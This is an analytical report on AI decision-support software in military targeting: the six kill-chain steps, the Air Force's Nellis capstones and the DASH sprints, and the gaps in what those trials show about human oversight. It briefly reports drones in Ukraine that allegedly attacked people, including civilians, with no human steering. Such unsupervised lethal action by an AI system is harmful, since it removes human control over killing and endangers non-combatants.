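# Human-machine teaming in the kill chain: what military trials have tested and what they leave unknown about the human role

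## The kill chain and the human's place in it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force attacks a target. The U.S. military counts six: find the target, fix its identity and position, track it, "target" it (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage it, and assess the result. Armed forces are testing software that does part of this work. They call the arrangement human-machine teaming, meaning that people and software divide a task and respond to each other. Software may search images while people set the priorities, or propose a weapon that an officer accepts or refuses. People keep more of the decision at some steps than at others, so saying that humans remain in control means little without specifying the step.

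The list of steps began as a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the U.S. Air Force Chief of Staff. In October 1996 he said that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

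### Dynamic targeting

Air forces plan most of their strikes days ahead. Planners put each target on an air tasking order, the schedule of a day's missions. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, most of these planning cycles last 72 to 96 hours, with about five orders in progress at any time. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that staff found too late for this cycle, or that have changed too much since. It has the same steps and checks as planned targeting, but staff may have to finish them in minutes.

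Moving targets are the usual example of dynamic targeting, though the Air Force calls it a mistake to equate dynamic with mobile. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a bridge already scheduled for a strike can need dynamic targeting if enemy troops reach it early. The Air Force revised this publication on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition adds requirements on mitigating civilian harm and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission. The previous edition describes the six steps in enough detail to follow one target through them.

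### One launcher, six steps

Suppose an enemy truck carrying an anti-ship missile leaves a warehouse before dawn. It needs a few minutes in an open field to fire, and then it will hide under trees. The truck is not on the day's schedule, so the job falls to the combat operations division of the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign.

Much of the find step happens before the truck moves. Commanders rank the kinds of target by importance, and intelligence staff choose which roads and fields to watch. Software can then scan the incoming images for anything unusual. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack using technology that the group says is already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In it, algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, one of them because unmarked trucks keep visiting a disused community centre. Airwars cautions that such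 programs may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. A person decides whether the shape on the road deserves a closer look.

That closer look is the fix step. Staff turn sensors onto the truck to identify it and locate it exactly, and someone has to decide whether a surveillance drone may leave its planned job to help. U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it is about to do. The second level could be the hard one for the truck, since a fuel tanker may look much the same from above. Object-recognition software can label the image, and other programs can check the drone's picture against radar or intercepted signals. Without positive identification, the staff have no valid target. They also estimate how long they have before the truck fires and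 disappears.

Tracking keeps sensors on the truck while the rest of the work goes on. If the truck passes behind a hill and the track breaks, the staff may have to fix it again, or find it again, and the truck that comes out on the far side may be a different one. Software can hold the track on a shared map. Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* describes a December 2024 event at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada where the Maven Smart System (Palantir's targeting software for the U.S. military) and a second program, Maverick, displayed simulated friendly and enemy tracks. People still decide which other jobs the sensors must give up to follow the truck.

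The target step holds most of the checks and can take longest. Staff decide what effect they want, such as destroying the truck or only stopping it from firing, and choose an effector (the missile, aircraft, jammer or other means of producing that effect). They check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may fight. Military lawyers advise on those rules and on the law of war. Staff also estimate collateral damage, the harm a weapon would probably do to civilians and their property. If a farmhouse stands beside the field, they may choose a smaller warhead or wait. Software can propose complete courses of action at this step, stating which forces would do what and when. The officer who led the Nellis event wanted more work on the accuracy of these recommendations of forces and weapons.

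Someone then has to approve the strike. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the theatre, can delegate that authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the chief of the combat operations division. The Air Force wants the authority to go to whoever has the best information and can communicate directly with the weapon's operator. For some sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint force commander.

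In the engage step, staff confirm again that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. A pilot who took off before the truck appeared may also need clearance from a battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight, often from a radar aircraft. Software can pass the coordinates and guide the missile. In the assess step, sensors record the strike's effects. Software can detect changes between images of the field taken before and after the strike, and a person decides whether to attack again.

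Staff establish a target's identity in the fix step, refine it while tracking and confirm it before engaging. Not every ally describes this the same way. In NATO's allied targeting doctrine (2016), Italy recorded its own position that in dynamic targeting forces acquire positive identification in the fix step. The difference matters for software because a wrong label from the fix step carries over into the later steps unless someone examines the target again rather than just rereading the label.

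Real attacks are also less orderly than the list. The Air Force advises staff to run steps in parallel where they can. If an armed drone finds the truck, finding and fixing may happen almost simultaneously, and targeting and engaging may not need lengthy approval.

### Why forces want a shorter chain

The oldest reason for haste is that a target such as a truck will leave. Another is the number of targets. General Kurilla, who formerly led U.S. Central Command, said the command built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", as quoted by ABC 17 News. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but teams can work on many targets in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each. Commanders also want smaller staffs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do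 with 20 people targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Both comparisons measure output and do not show how many of the targets the staff identified correctly.

The U.S. Air Force lists several risks of acting in haste. Staff have less time to coordinate, to study threats to the aircrew, or to think about fuse settings and the direction of attack, and they may have to use a poorly suited weapon because it is the one nearby. Friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and two units attacking the same truck become more likely. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the danger to ships that the missile could hit. Several of the Air Force's remedies for slowness need no AI, such as setting clear priorities before the fighting starts, rehearsing procedures and keeping aircraft waiting on call. If a trial introduces new software and new procedures together, evaluators may therefore credit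 the software with time that the procedures saved.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 questioned whether people can still check what they approve at the new pace. Oliverio (2026) covers the hearing in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Software that recommends and weapons that attack

A decision-support system such as Maven analyses data and makes recommendations, which a person accepts or rejects. If that person does nothing, no attack takes place. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

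Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reported cases of the second kind, both from Ukraine in 2026. A Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones without a communications link had used onboard AI to identify and attack Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that nobody had been steering it. The evidence for both cases is thin, since it consists of the developer's claim and an inference from the Russian drone's hardware.

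Officials and suppliers rely on this distinction. One person involved in providing targeting tools told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the AI informs the decision-makers and that a trained targeting officer decides with better data. That may well be true when the officer has time and other sources. The analyst in Airwars' fictional story has neither. Software scores a man seven out of ten for how likely he is to belong to the opposing army, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, some of it machine-translated from a dialect he cannot read, and he reviews only part of it before confirming. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show how a person can hold a formal veto while depending on the software for everything he knows about the target.

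The term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this as a critical gap in Pentagon policy.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about the human role uses three labels. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person monitoring it steps in. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person can stop it.

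These labels now appear in US military doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and NDTV published the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both positions can be true, since the official was describing the present and the revision also looks ahead. But their meaning depends on which actions count as initiated by AI and which decisions count as critical. For example, software that picks a truck out of ten thousand images has initiated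 something, even if a colonel approves the strike.

The official standards listed by The Cove, an Australian Army website, also do not specify which steps in the kill chain require a human. The United States requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, the United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

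Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a more useful description in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Two hypothetical crews hunting the same truck show what the loop labels leave out.

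| Function | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Officers direct each drone | Software directs the drones |
| Analysing it | Analysts identify the truck from the images | Software labels the truck and attaches a confidence score |
| Choosing | An officer compares several weapons and picks one | Software puts forward one weapon and an officer approves it |
| Acting | The pilot releases the weapon | The pilot releases the weapon |

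Both crews have a human in the loop, because no weapon leaves the aircraft until a person acts. But an officer in crew A who doubts that the truck is a launcher can ask the analyst who looked at it. Crew B has no such analyst, so the officer would have to start the identification again while the truck gets ready to fire. A crew may also automate the action rather than the judgement. They may identify the truck by eye and choose the weapon themselves, then fire a missile that steers itself to the target, so that people make the judgements but the action is almost completely automated.

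### What a trial can prove

Armed forces try out such software in very different kinds of events. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, in conditions that its makers or sponsors chose. If visiting generals watch a program pick out a truck in recorded drone video, they learn that it can do so, but little about how often it would miss.

An exercise puts whole units through a scenario, largely to train them. It can expose unexpected problems, such as dropped data links, tired staff, or software that does not work with another unit's radios. But the opponent, the weather, the procedures and the staff's experience all vary between exercises along with the software, so if a brigade strikes faster than it did last year, an exercise cannot show how much of the gain came from the software.

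Measuring the software's effect requires a controlled experiment in which comparable crews hunt the same trucks with and without it. The researchers assign crews to the two conditions at random, or have every crew work in both, and define errors in advance. They can then attribute a difference to the software, for those crews and that task. The experiment doesn't establish whether the difference would hold for a frightened crew in the third week of a war, and a good exercise may be more informative about that.

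The military uses the word "experiment" more loosely. The Nellis event used simulated data and was meant to assess speed, scale and accuracy, but Henley doesn't mention any crews working through the same scenario without the software. The event was also preparation for a later exercise.

To test the human role, a trial also needs software that is sometimes wrong, and the people must not know when. If the software were always right, agreeing with it would always be the correct answer. When it can be wrong, people can fail either by accepting its errors or by rejecting its correct output.

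Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might accept the machine's label "launcher" on a fuel tanker without studying the picture.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is reliable enough to follow. For example, an analyst might distrust a dependable program that has correctly labeled a launcher, and send another drone to check while the launcher fires and drives away.

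## The US Air Force's targeting experiments at Nellis, 2022 to 2025

The December 2024 event at Nellis was one of a series run by the 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis. The squadron is a battle lab where serving operators try out command-and-control software before the Air Force decides whether to buy it. Command and control means deciding what forces should do, passing on the orders and following the results. The squadron's larger events are called capstones. Real operators work at real workstations, while a simulation supplies the aircraft, the ships and the enemy.

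### Timing decisions, 2022 and 2023

In *US, allies and partners integrate for dynamic targeting kill-chain automation experiments*, Henley quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall as saying that the squadron's 2022 event had proved that command and control can be measured. He thought the Air Force had neglected the idea because people saw command as an art.

Zall's team had spent a year breaking battle management down into its smallest functions. At the 2022 event, from 5 to 9 December, it tested the first of these, "match effect", which means choosing an effector for a target. The squadron's software engineers had built a dashboard to log how people and systems performed, with time as the main measure. In SIGNAL Media's *Capstone Event Propels C3 and the Future of ABMS*, Colonel Frederick Coleman, who commanded the squadron's parent wing, explained that observers time a person doing a function, say,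 ten times with the existing tools and take the average, then time the same function with the new tool. Coleman gave 12 seconds as an example baseline, but the article reports no results.

Operators worked through three scenarios in three days, using both current and future systems. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Battle Lab accelerates battle management* (2023), the squadron also gathered their opinions of the products. The event showed that parts of command and control can be timed, which is a narrower finding than Zall's. On time alone, a crew that picks an unsuitable missile in eight seconds would score better than one that picks the right missile in twelve. Practice could also distort the comparison. Coleman did not mention which systems the operators used first, and if they all started with the current ones, they would know the task better by the time they reached the future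 ones. Half of them should therefore start with the future systems.

He concluded that the Air Force's processes were "far too manual", with people standing between one computer and the next, and that Zall's model would help to find the places where humans should not be in the loop. Some of this work is probably copying data between screens, which is slow and prone to typing errors. But an officer copying coordinates may also notice that they fall on a village, and timing the process would show only the delay.

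The squadron measured more in the 2023 capstone, where participants from Japan, Germany, France and New Zealand, along with students from the U.S. Air Force Weapons School, matched effectors to targets in an experiment with AI-enabled software. One group used one system and a control group used another. The squadron compared the speed and quality of their decisions and how confident people were in the solutions they reached with the software. Recording both confidence and quality can reveal when people are sure of a bad answer. Henley gives no results, though, and does not explain how the squadron assigned people to the groups. It is also unclear whether the control group's software used AI. If it did, the experiment could show which program worked better, but not what AI added.

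The squadron held two capstones in 2024. At the first, in June, its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, said that removing some manual steps would let operators concentrate on harder tasks that only people can do. Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, tech experimentations to shorten the kill chain* also reports that lessons from that event went into the targeting procedures for Bamboo Eagle, a large Air Force exercise. Results from these experiments can therefore change unit training within months.

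### Capstone 24B, December 2024

Capstone 24B, the second capstone of 2024, ran from 2 to 12 December. The squadron gave the Maven Smart System and Maverick to a dynamic targeting team, known as a cell. The experiment focused on the steps from fix to target. The targets were on land and at sea. Some were mobile, and others were "on-call" targets, for which planners prepare a strike in advance without setting a time.

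The squadron's modelling staff generated the data. Maven and Maverick displayed the simulated tracks and took in planning data, and operators used the shared map to assign and control forces. The firmest technical finding in Henley's account is that the software could do this. The finding leaves out much of the difficulty of the fix step, because a simulated track may arrive already correctly labelled. Henley does not mention whether the squadron gave any tracks wrong labels.

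The cell's members worked from the Tactical Operations Center-Light, a mobile kit that combines hundreds of data feeds into one picture of the airspace. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force is experimenting with AI-enabled tech for battle management*, this was the kit's first successful integration with Maven at a live exercise. American, British and Canadian personnel formed the battle management team, and for the first time a Canadian officer, Major Cody-Jean Carignan, led it. British and Canadian participants elsewhere could see the same data over a network. Battle managers also served in the targeting cell.

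Carl Rossini, an officer who works on the kit, told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had learned about the roles people should have in such a cell. Captain Edwardo Ramirez, who led the event, was pleased at how quickly the allied crew had started working as a team, without conflicts over procedure. These observations about people are useful, but the new kit and division of labour could also account for any gain in speed.

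According to Henley, the experiments produced data showing that automation has the "potential" to help. Ramirez was more tentative, saying he expected the data would ultimately show a benefit. The press release came out on 10 February 2025, about two months after the event, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Shadow Operations Center Includes Five Eyes Nations in Automation Experimentation Exercise*. It gives no figure for speed, scale or accuracy. SIGNAL Media and DefenseScoop did not add one in their coverage, and Henley's reports on the squadron's later experiments do not give one for this event.

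Speed, the time per target, and scale, the number of targets a team can handle, are fairly easy to interpret. Accuracy is harder, because someone has to decide what the right answer was. Ramirez said that the AI could quickly learn senior decision-makers' preferences and offer solutions to suit, and that the next step was for it to do so more accurately. If a commander habitually sends the nearest aircraft, even when it carries a poor weapon for the job, software that learns the habit will propose the nearest aircraft, and the commander will probably accept. His acceptance rate would go up while the quality of the strikes stayed the same. So someone other than the commander it learned from needs to judge the software's accuracy.

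Finney told DefenseScoop that the software still had gaps that people had to fill, but didn't list them. Readers would learn more about the human role from such a list than from anything the squadron has published on Capstone 24B.

### Experiment 3, June 2025

The squadron planned four experiments for 2025, leading up to a capstone. The third, from 4 to 13 June, was better designed for studying recommendations. An AI application developed under Maven gave dynamic targeting teams real-time recommendations. The operators also developed courses of action without relying on it, and the squadron compared the two side by side while observers recorded the differences. Captain Abby Brown, the lead planner, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* that her team had scaled the scenario to focus less on the quantity of recommendations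 and more on their accuracy.

When an operator at an event like Capstone 24B accepts the software's suggestion, an observer cannot easily tell whether he judged it sound or just went along with it. In a side-by-side design, the operator has his own plan to compare with the machine's. Both plans also deal with the same target at the same moment, so neither side gets easier targets or better weather.

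Here is how the results could be used. Imagine 100 targets, with independent experts judging whether each plan was workable. The numbers are invented.

| | Software's plan workable | Software's plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' plan workable | 70 | 10 |
| Operators' plan unworkable | 15 | 5 |

The software produces 85 workable plans and the operators produce 80, but 95 of the targets have at least one workable plan. A team that always picked the better plan would get 95 right, and a team that always deferred to the software would get 85. In the worst case, a team that picked the wrong plan whenever only one worked would get 70, fewer than the operators managed alone. The software's value to this team depends mostly on which plan people choose in those 25 cases.

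The side-by-side comparison can identify those 25 cases, but it cannot show what people would do in them. To test that, the squadron would need a third condition in which operators see the software's plan and then make the final choice. The public accounts also do not specify when operators saw the software's recommendation during the side-by-side comparison. If they saw it before settling on their own plan, it may have influenced them and made the two plans more alike than they would otherwise have been.

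Using fewer targets makes the accuracy figures more trustworthy, because operators have time to plan properly and observers have time to examine the plans. But it also makes the test less like the days the Air Force wants this software for, when there are too many targets for that. Under such a load, operators' own plans would probably get worse, and so would their checking of the software's plans. A fair test would repeat the same comparison with more targets and measure how each score changes.

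The squadron has released no scores from Experiment 3. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Battle Lab Advances Kill Chain* (2025), which reproduces the official release, reports that the differences between the two sets of plans highlighted human strengths such as intuition, experience and situational awareness. That may be right, but the differences alone do not show which plans were better. Experience may lead an operator to reject a bad recommendation, or to stick with a familiar weapon when the software has found a better one.

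The event also produced more user observations than any earlier event in the squadron's history. This count of notes and comments reflects the effort put into watching the operators and doesn't measure how well they did. SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain* reports that the squadron planned to compile a short summary and a full after-action report for Air Combat Command and the Air Force's leadership.

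### The capstone of November 2025

The series ended with a capstone from 17 to 21 November. Henley's *Capstone 2025* describes a more deliberate approach to collecting data. The scenario, targets and air tasking orders stayed the same every day, while conditions grew more complex over the five days. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* lists complications including more capable threats, bad weather, shortages of aircraft and weapons, and closed air bases.

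This event is the series' clearest public example of people correcting the software. Captain Stephanie Albanese, the experiment director, said that operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's targeting recommendations early on. They changed its settings to specify what it should prioritise, and its recommendations became more accurate as the week went on.

This encouraging story shows operators doing more than pressing "accept", but it doesn't show how reliably they catch errors, because it includes only the discrepancies that someone noticed. To estimate a detection rate, the squadron would have had to plant errors or have experts review every recommendation afterwards. Albanese's description also suggests that at least some of the discrepancies concerned priorities. Operators can see fairly easily when the software ranks targets differently than they would, but it is much harder for them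 to spot a false premise, such as a wrong radar position, when the software also supplies the map.

The repeated scenario also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Keeping the targets constant lets analysts compare Tuesday with Thursday, but by Thursday the operators had seen the targets several times and had adjusted Maverick while working on them. Its recommendations may have improved only for that scenario. A sixth day with unfamiliar targets would have tested this.

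The capstone also gave more attention to dynamic mission replanning. Operators in the Joint Battle Watch, one part of the exercise, had to adjust the plan when aircraft dropped out or the situation changed. The organisers also gave them problems involving non-kinetic effects, which are produced without a physical strike, for example by jamming or a cyber operation. Another Maven tool automatically updated the list of friendly forces. With this software, the operators generated more than 300 solutions while tracking over 500 assets.

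Approving a revised plan may be harder than approving the choice of weapon for one target. If software moves a fighter to a new target, its old target needs another aircraft, and a tanker may have to move too. An officer cannot trace these changes by hand across 500 assets, so the officer's approval depends on the list of friendly forces being correct. If the list shows an aircraft as available when it is short of fuel, a plan that uses it will look workable.

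Henley does not report how many of the 300 solutions were workable or how many the operators adopted. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* does report the speed and validity of the machines' recommendations in a separate set of trials at the squadron, the DASH software sprints.

Working with the other services exposed a more basic problem. Navy personnel joined the dynamic targeting cell at Nellis, while Army and Marine Corps participants connected remotely. Finney told DefenseScoop that the services' systems used different data formats, and that much of the work went into aligning the data the Marines, Army and Air Force exchanged in Maven. Maven also became able to receive a standard type of data-link message from the teams controlling aircraft. Where such a connection is missing, someone has to relay the information by hand or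 the operators go without it. Recommendations based on incomplete data could be wrong even if the software processed that data correctly.

Britain tested its own AI tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel, and British personnel used it to generate courses of action. Finney called the direct comparison with the American systems unparalleled. Two programs built separately could help the people supervising them, because a disagreement would mark a case that deserves a closer look, but how often they disagreed is not public.

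In SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor*, Finney called Maven "highly capable" overall and said the detailed analysis of its performance was in the after-action report, which was too sensitive to release. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of the software's weaknesses would help an enemy. A single rate, such as how often operators correctly rejected a recommendation, would reveal much less.

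In his speech when he handed over command of the squadron on 29 May 2026, Finney said that the results of its experiments had become accepted tactics, formal requirements and purchasing decisions (DVIDS, *Schultz takes the helm at 805th CTS, aims to accelerate innovation*).

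## The Air Force's DASH sprints, 2025 and 2026

The squadron at Nellis also hosts a series of smaller trials, and the Air Force has published some numbers from them. It calls each trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Over about two weeks, companies write small programs alongside battle managers at the squadron's unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. The organisers then compare how the battle managers perform with and without the software. Each of the three sprints in 2025 dealt with one kind of decision.

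### The Transformational Model

The kinds of decision come from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which grew out of Colonel Zall's attempt to break battle management into its smallest functions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* counts 52 functions in the whole model, 13 of them in battle management. For each function, the model describes a decision someone has to make and the information they need. The model is closer to a job description that programmers can use as a specification, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* calls it an AI.

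The 2025 sprints covered three of the 13 functions. Suppose a radar picks up the truck with the anti-ship missile. "Perceive actionable entity" means working out what forces could do about the truck, what the commander would want and what the rules allow. The answer might be to destroy it within ten minutes. "Match effectors" means choosing the missile, aircraft or jammer for the job. "Generate battle courses of action" means adding the rest of the plan, such as a route, a time and a tanker to refuel the aircraft.

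Air Force analysts had watched staff at regional headquarters and could describe how they worked, but could not tell whether they worked well. Zall's team therefore wrote the model to try to set down what any staff must decide, whatever its tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, who then led the team, said the team still had to prove the model.

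Colonel John Ohlund, who now directs the team, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the sprints are partly meant to do that. But even if software written from the model speeds up a crew, software written without it might have done just as well. The model may also omit useful work that nobody recognised as a decision, such as an officer's glance at the map while copying coordinates.

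### How a sprint runs

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) set out the plan for the first DASH. On Monday 31 March 2025, developers would attend lessons on the model and watch a crew fight a simulated battle without any new software. They would spend the rest of the week writing microservices, small programs that each do one job and can pass the result to other programs. The following Monday they could try the programs in another simulated battle, and the final runs would take place from 8 to 10 April. Each company could send up to four people.

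Developers sit near the battle managers and ask them about code names, chat messages or crew roles, which helps companies that have never seen the work. Finney, then the squadron's commander, said the sprints could prove objectively that "the process was better" without ranking the companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

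The squadron had hosted a shorter forerunner from 9 to 13 September 2024. Eight companies and the squadron's own programmers wrote software to generate courses of action, and battle managers examined it over the last two days. The organisers assessed its speed, correctness, completeness and ease of use. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team before Ohlund, explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that completeness meant whether the software took account of every available effector, because it should not hide good options from the operator.

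Cannon said that the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but that the team did not yet have data reliable enough for final claims. He was also pleased that some of the programs "made the decision for the human". In the model, each function is called a decision, so he probably meant that the software chose a course of action, though a person could still have refused the strike.

### DASH 1, April 2025

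Four companies and the squadron's programmers wrote software for "perceive actionable entity", and American and Canadian battle managers used it. An entity could be an enemy aircraft to attack or a friendly one to resupply. For each entity, the software had to propose changes to bring about and state the time available and any limits, such as rules of engagement. It also had to point out conflicts between proposals, such as when one officer wants to destroy a radar and another wants to keep listening to its signals.

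In Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Zall says that machines can take over some decisions so that people can concentrate on those needing moral judgement. These two kinds of decision are hard to separate when software works out what is desirable and permissible. If the software classes an attack on a building as permitted under the rules, the operator who sees "destroy" on a list may assume that someone has already considered who is inside.

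*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes Cannon's initial results. The average decision time for battle managers working with software fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

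Only the sevenfold figure describes people and software working together. The other results describe the software's output and do not show how much of it the crew used. Cannon's statement about errors could mean that the error rate stayed the same or that the number of errors did. For example, a crew alone might produce 20 valid solutions and 5 invalid ones. At the same error rate, software that produced 60 valid solutions would also produce 15 invalid ones, so the crew would have three times as many mistakes to catch. With the same number of errors, it would produce only 5 invalid ones, which would make it much more accurate than the crew.

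The crew worked without the software first, then used it in a similar but not identical scenario so that they could not simply repeat earlier answers. But by the final runs, they had spent days explaining this one function to programmers and practising it with prototypes, so they would probably have been faster even with their old tools. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but no one can estimate from the published results how much it contributed.

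The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the software, but that was impossible because nobody had written it yet. The organisers could instead have asked the crew to repeat the unaided run on the last day. If the crew's unaided decision time had halved by then, the software would account for a 3.5-fold gain rather than a sevenfold one.

The laboratory had also planned to count the decisions that crews missed and to measure their confidence in the software's solutions. Responding to twice as many problems suggests they missed fewer, but Cannon did not say how many problems there were. If there were 40, for example, crews could have gone from answering 8 to answering 17 and still missed most of them. On confidence, Henley reports only anecdotes from battle managers who felt the tools had helped.

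### DASH 2, July and August 2025

In the second sprint, six companies and a squadron team worked on "match effectors". Battle managers directed a simulated air attack on enemy territory and could call on aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. The software read each tasking and ranked the available effectors, often with reasons.

Several battle managers found the other services' weapons difficult to use, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he lacked the training to make full use of such systems. Software could help him by suggesting the satellite,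 but without that training he would be less able to tell when a suggestion was bad.

The U.S. Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as humans.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a more cautious account that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's courses of action were not completely viable.

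The published speeds differ so much that it helps to set them side by side.

| Account | Crew alone | Software | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | Not given | Not given | 16 times |
| Claude, in Breaking Defense, per set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| The same figures, per option | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |

Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold gain from Claude's numbers. The arithmetic is right, but the gain has little to do with how soon a crew could act, because a crew needs only one good option and someone has to choose it. If people take 16 minutes to produce options and two more to pick one, software that produces the options in eight seconds makes that step 120 times faster. The whole job becomes only about eight times faster, because people still take two minutes to pick. Ohlund's figure of 16 may cover a longer part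 of the process than Claude's, although Ohlund also described it as the speed of the machines' recommendations.

The counts of options do not match either. If 6,000 solutions covered 20 problems, each problem had about 300, which is 100 times the three that Claude's human staff produced. Claude's figure for the software was ten, only about three times as many as his staff produced. The 30-fold figure lies between these two ratios. Claude may have been describing a shortlist, and the companies may have counted every combination their software calculated. The software also updated its rankings as the battle changed, so the same pairing of missile and target may have been counted more than once.

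The Air Force may instead have compared totals for the hour. At 16 minutes per problem, a crew would get through about four problems and produce 11 options. Software that offered ten options for each of 20 problems would produce 200, about 18 times as many. This is closer to 30 times, but part of the gain would come from covering more problems rather than from offering more options for each.

Nobody could read 300 options for one target during a battle, so a crew would depend on the software's ranking. It would be more useful to know how often the top option was workable than how many options the software produced, but the Air Force has not published that figure. Ohlund said that one company's recommendations were about 70% viable and valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate. Developers can often correct errors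 they have seen, but only testing on new problems would show whether the change had introduced others.

### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, mistakenly match an infrared weapon to a target without taking account of cloud. An infrared sensor detects heat, which thick cloud can block. The proposal may be right in every other respect, with an aircraft that is near enough and carries a weapon that would destroy the target on a clear day.

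An operator in a hurry could easily accept such a plan. It would be much easier to reject a proposal to send a tank on an air mission, which Breaking Defense gives as an example of the errors that did not occur. Catching subtle errors takes more expertise, but part of the software's appeal is that it can suggest weapons the operator does not know well.

Missing weather data probably caused this mistake. Finney told DefenseScoop that some of the software's decisions in the sprints were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied variables for weather. A person would consider the weather without being told to, he said, but an algorithm has to be trained on it. Better programming can't fix this omission if the software never receives the data. The software recommended a real weapon, and its choice was correct for a simplified world without clouds. The mistake was therefore not a hallucination,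 meaning output that an AI has made up, although The War Zone's headline uses that term.

Claude's account does not necessarily contradict the claim that the software was about as accurate as people, who may have made just as many mistakes. But people and software can make different mistakes at the same rate. If the crew forgets what a jammer can do and the software fails to account for the weather, each could correct the other. If both fail to account for the weather, the crew is faster with the software and no less accurate, but neither would catch a plan that the weather makes unworkable.

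### DASH 3, September 2025

In the third sprint, six companies and the squadron's programmers built software to generate full courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Besides planning airstrikes, they had to find new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, investigate an unusual electronic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship. A course of action for a bomber might include several possible routes, each needing different surveillance, refuelling and jamming support.

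Ohlund, quoted by DVIDS, said the software could produce such plans in under a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. The best program's options were 97% viable and tactically valid. Operators without the software typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators considered 48% of their options viable and valid.

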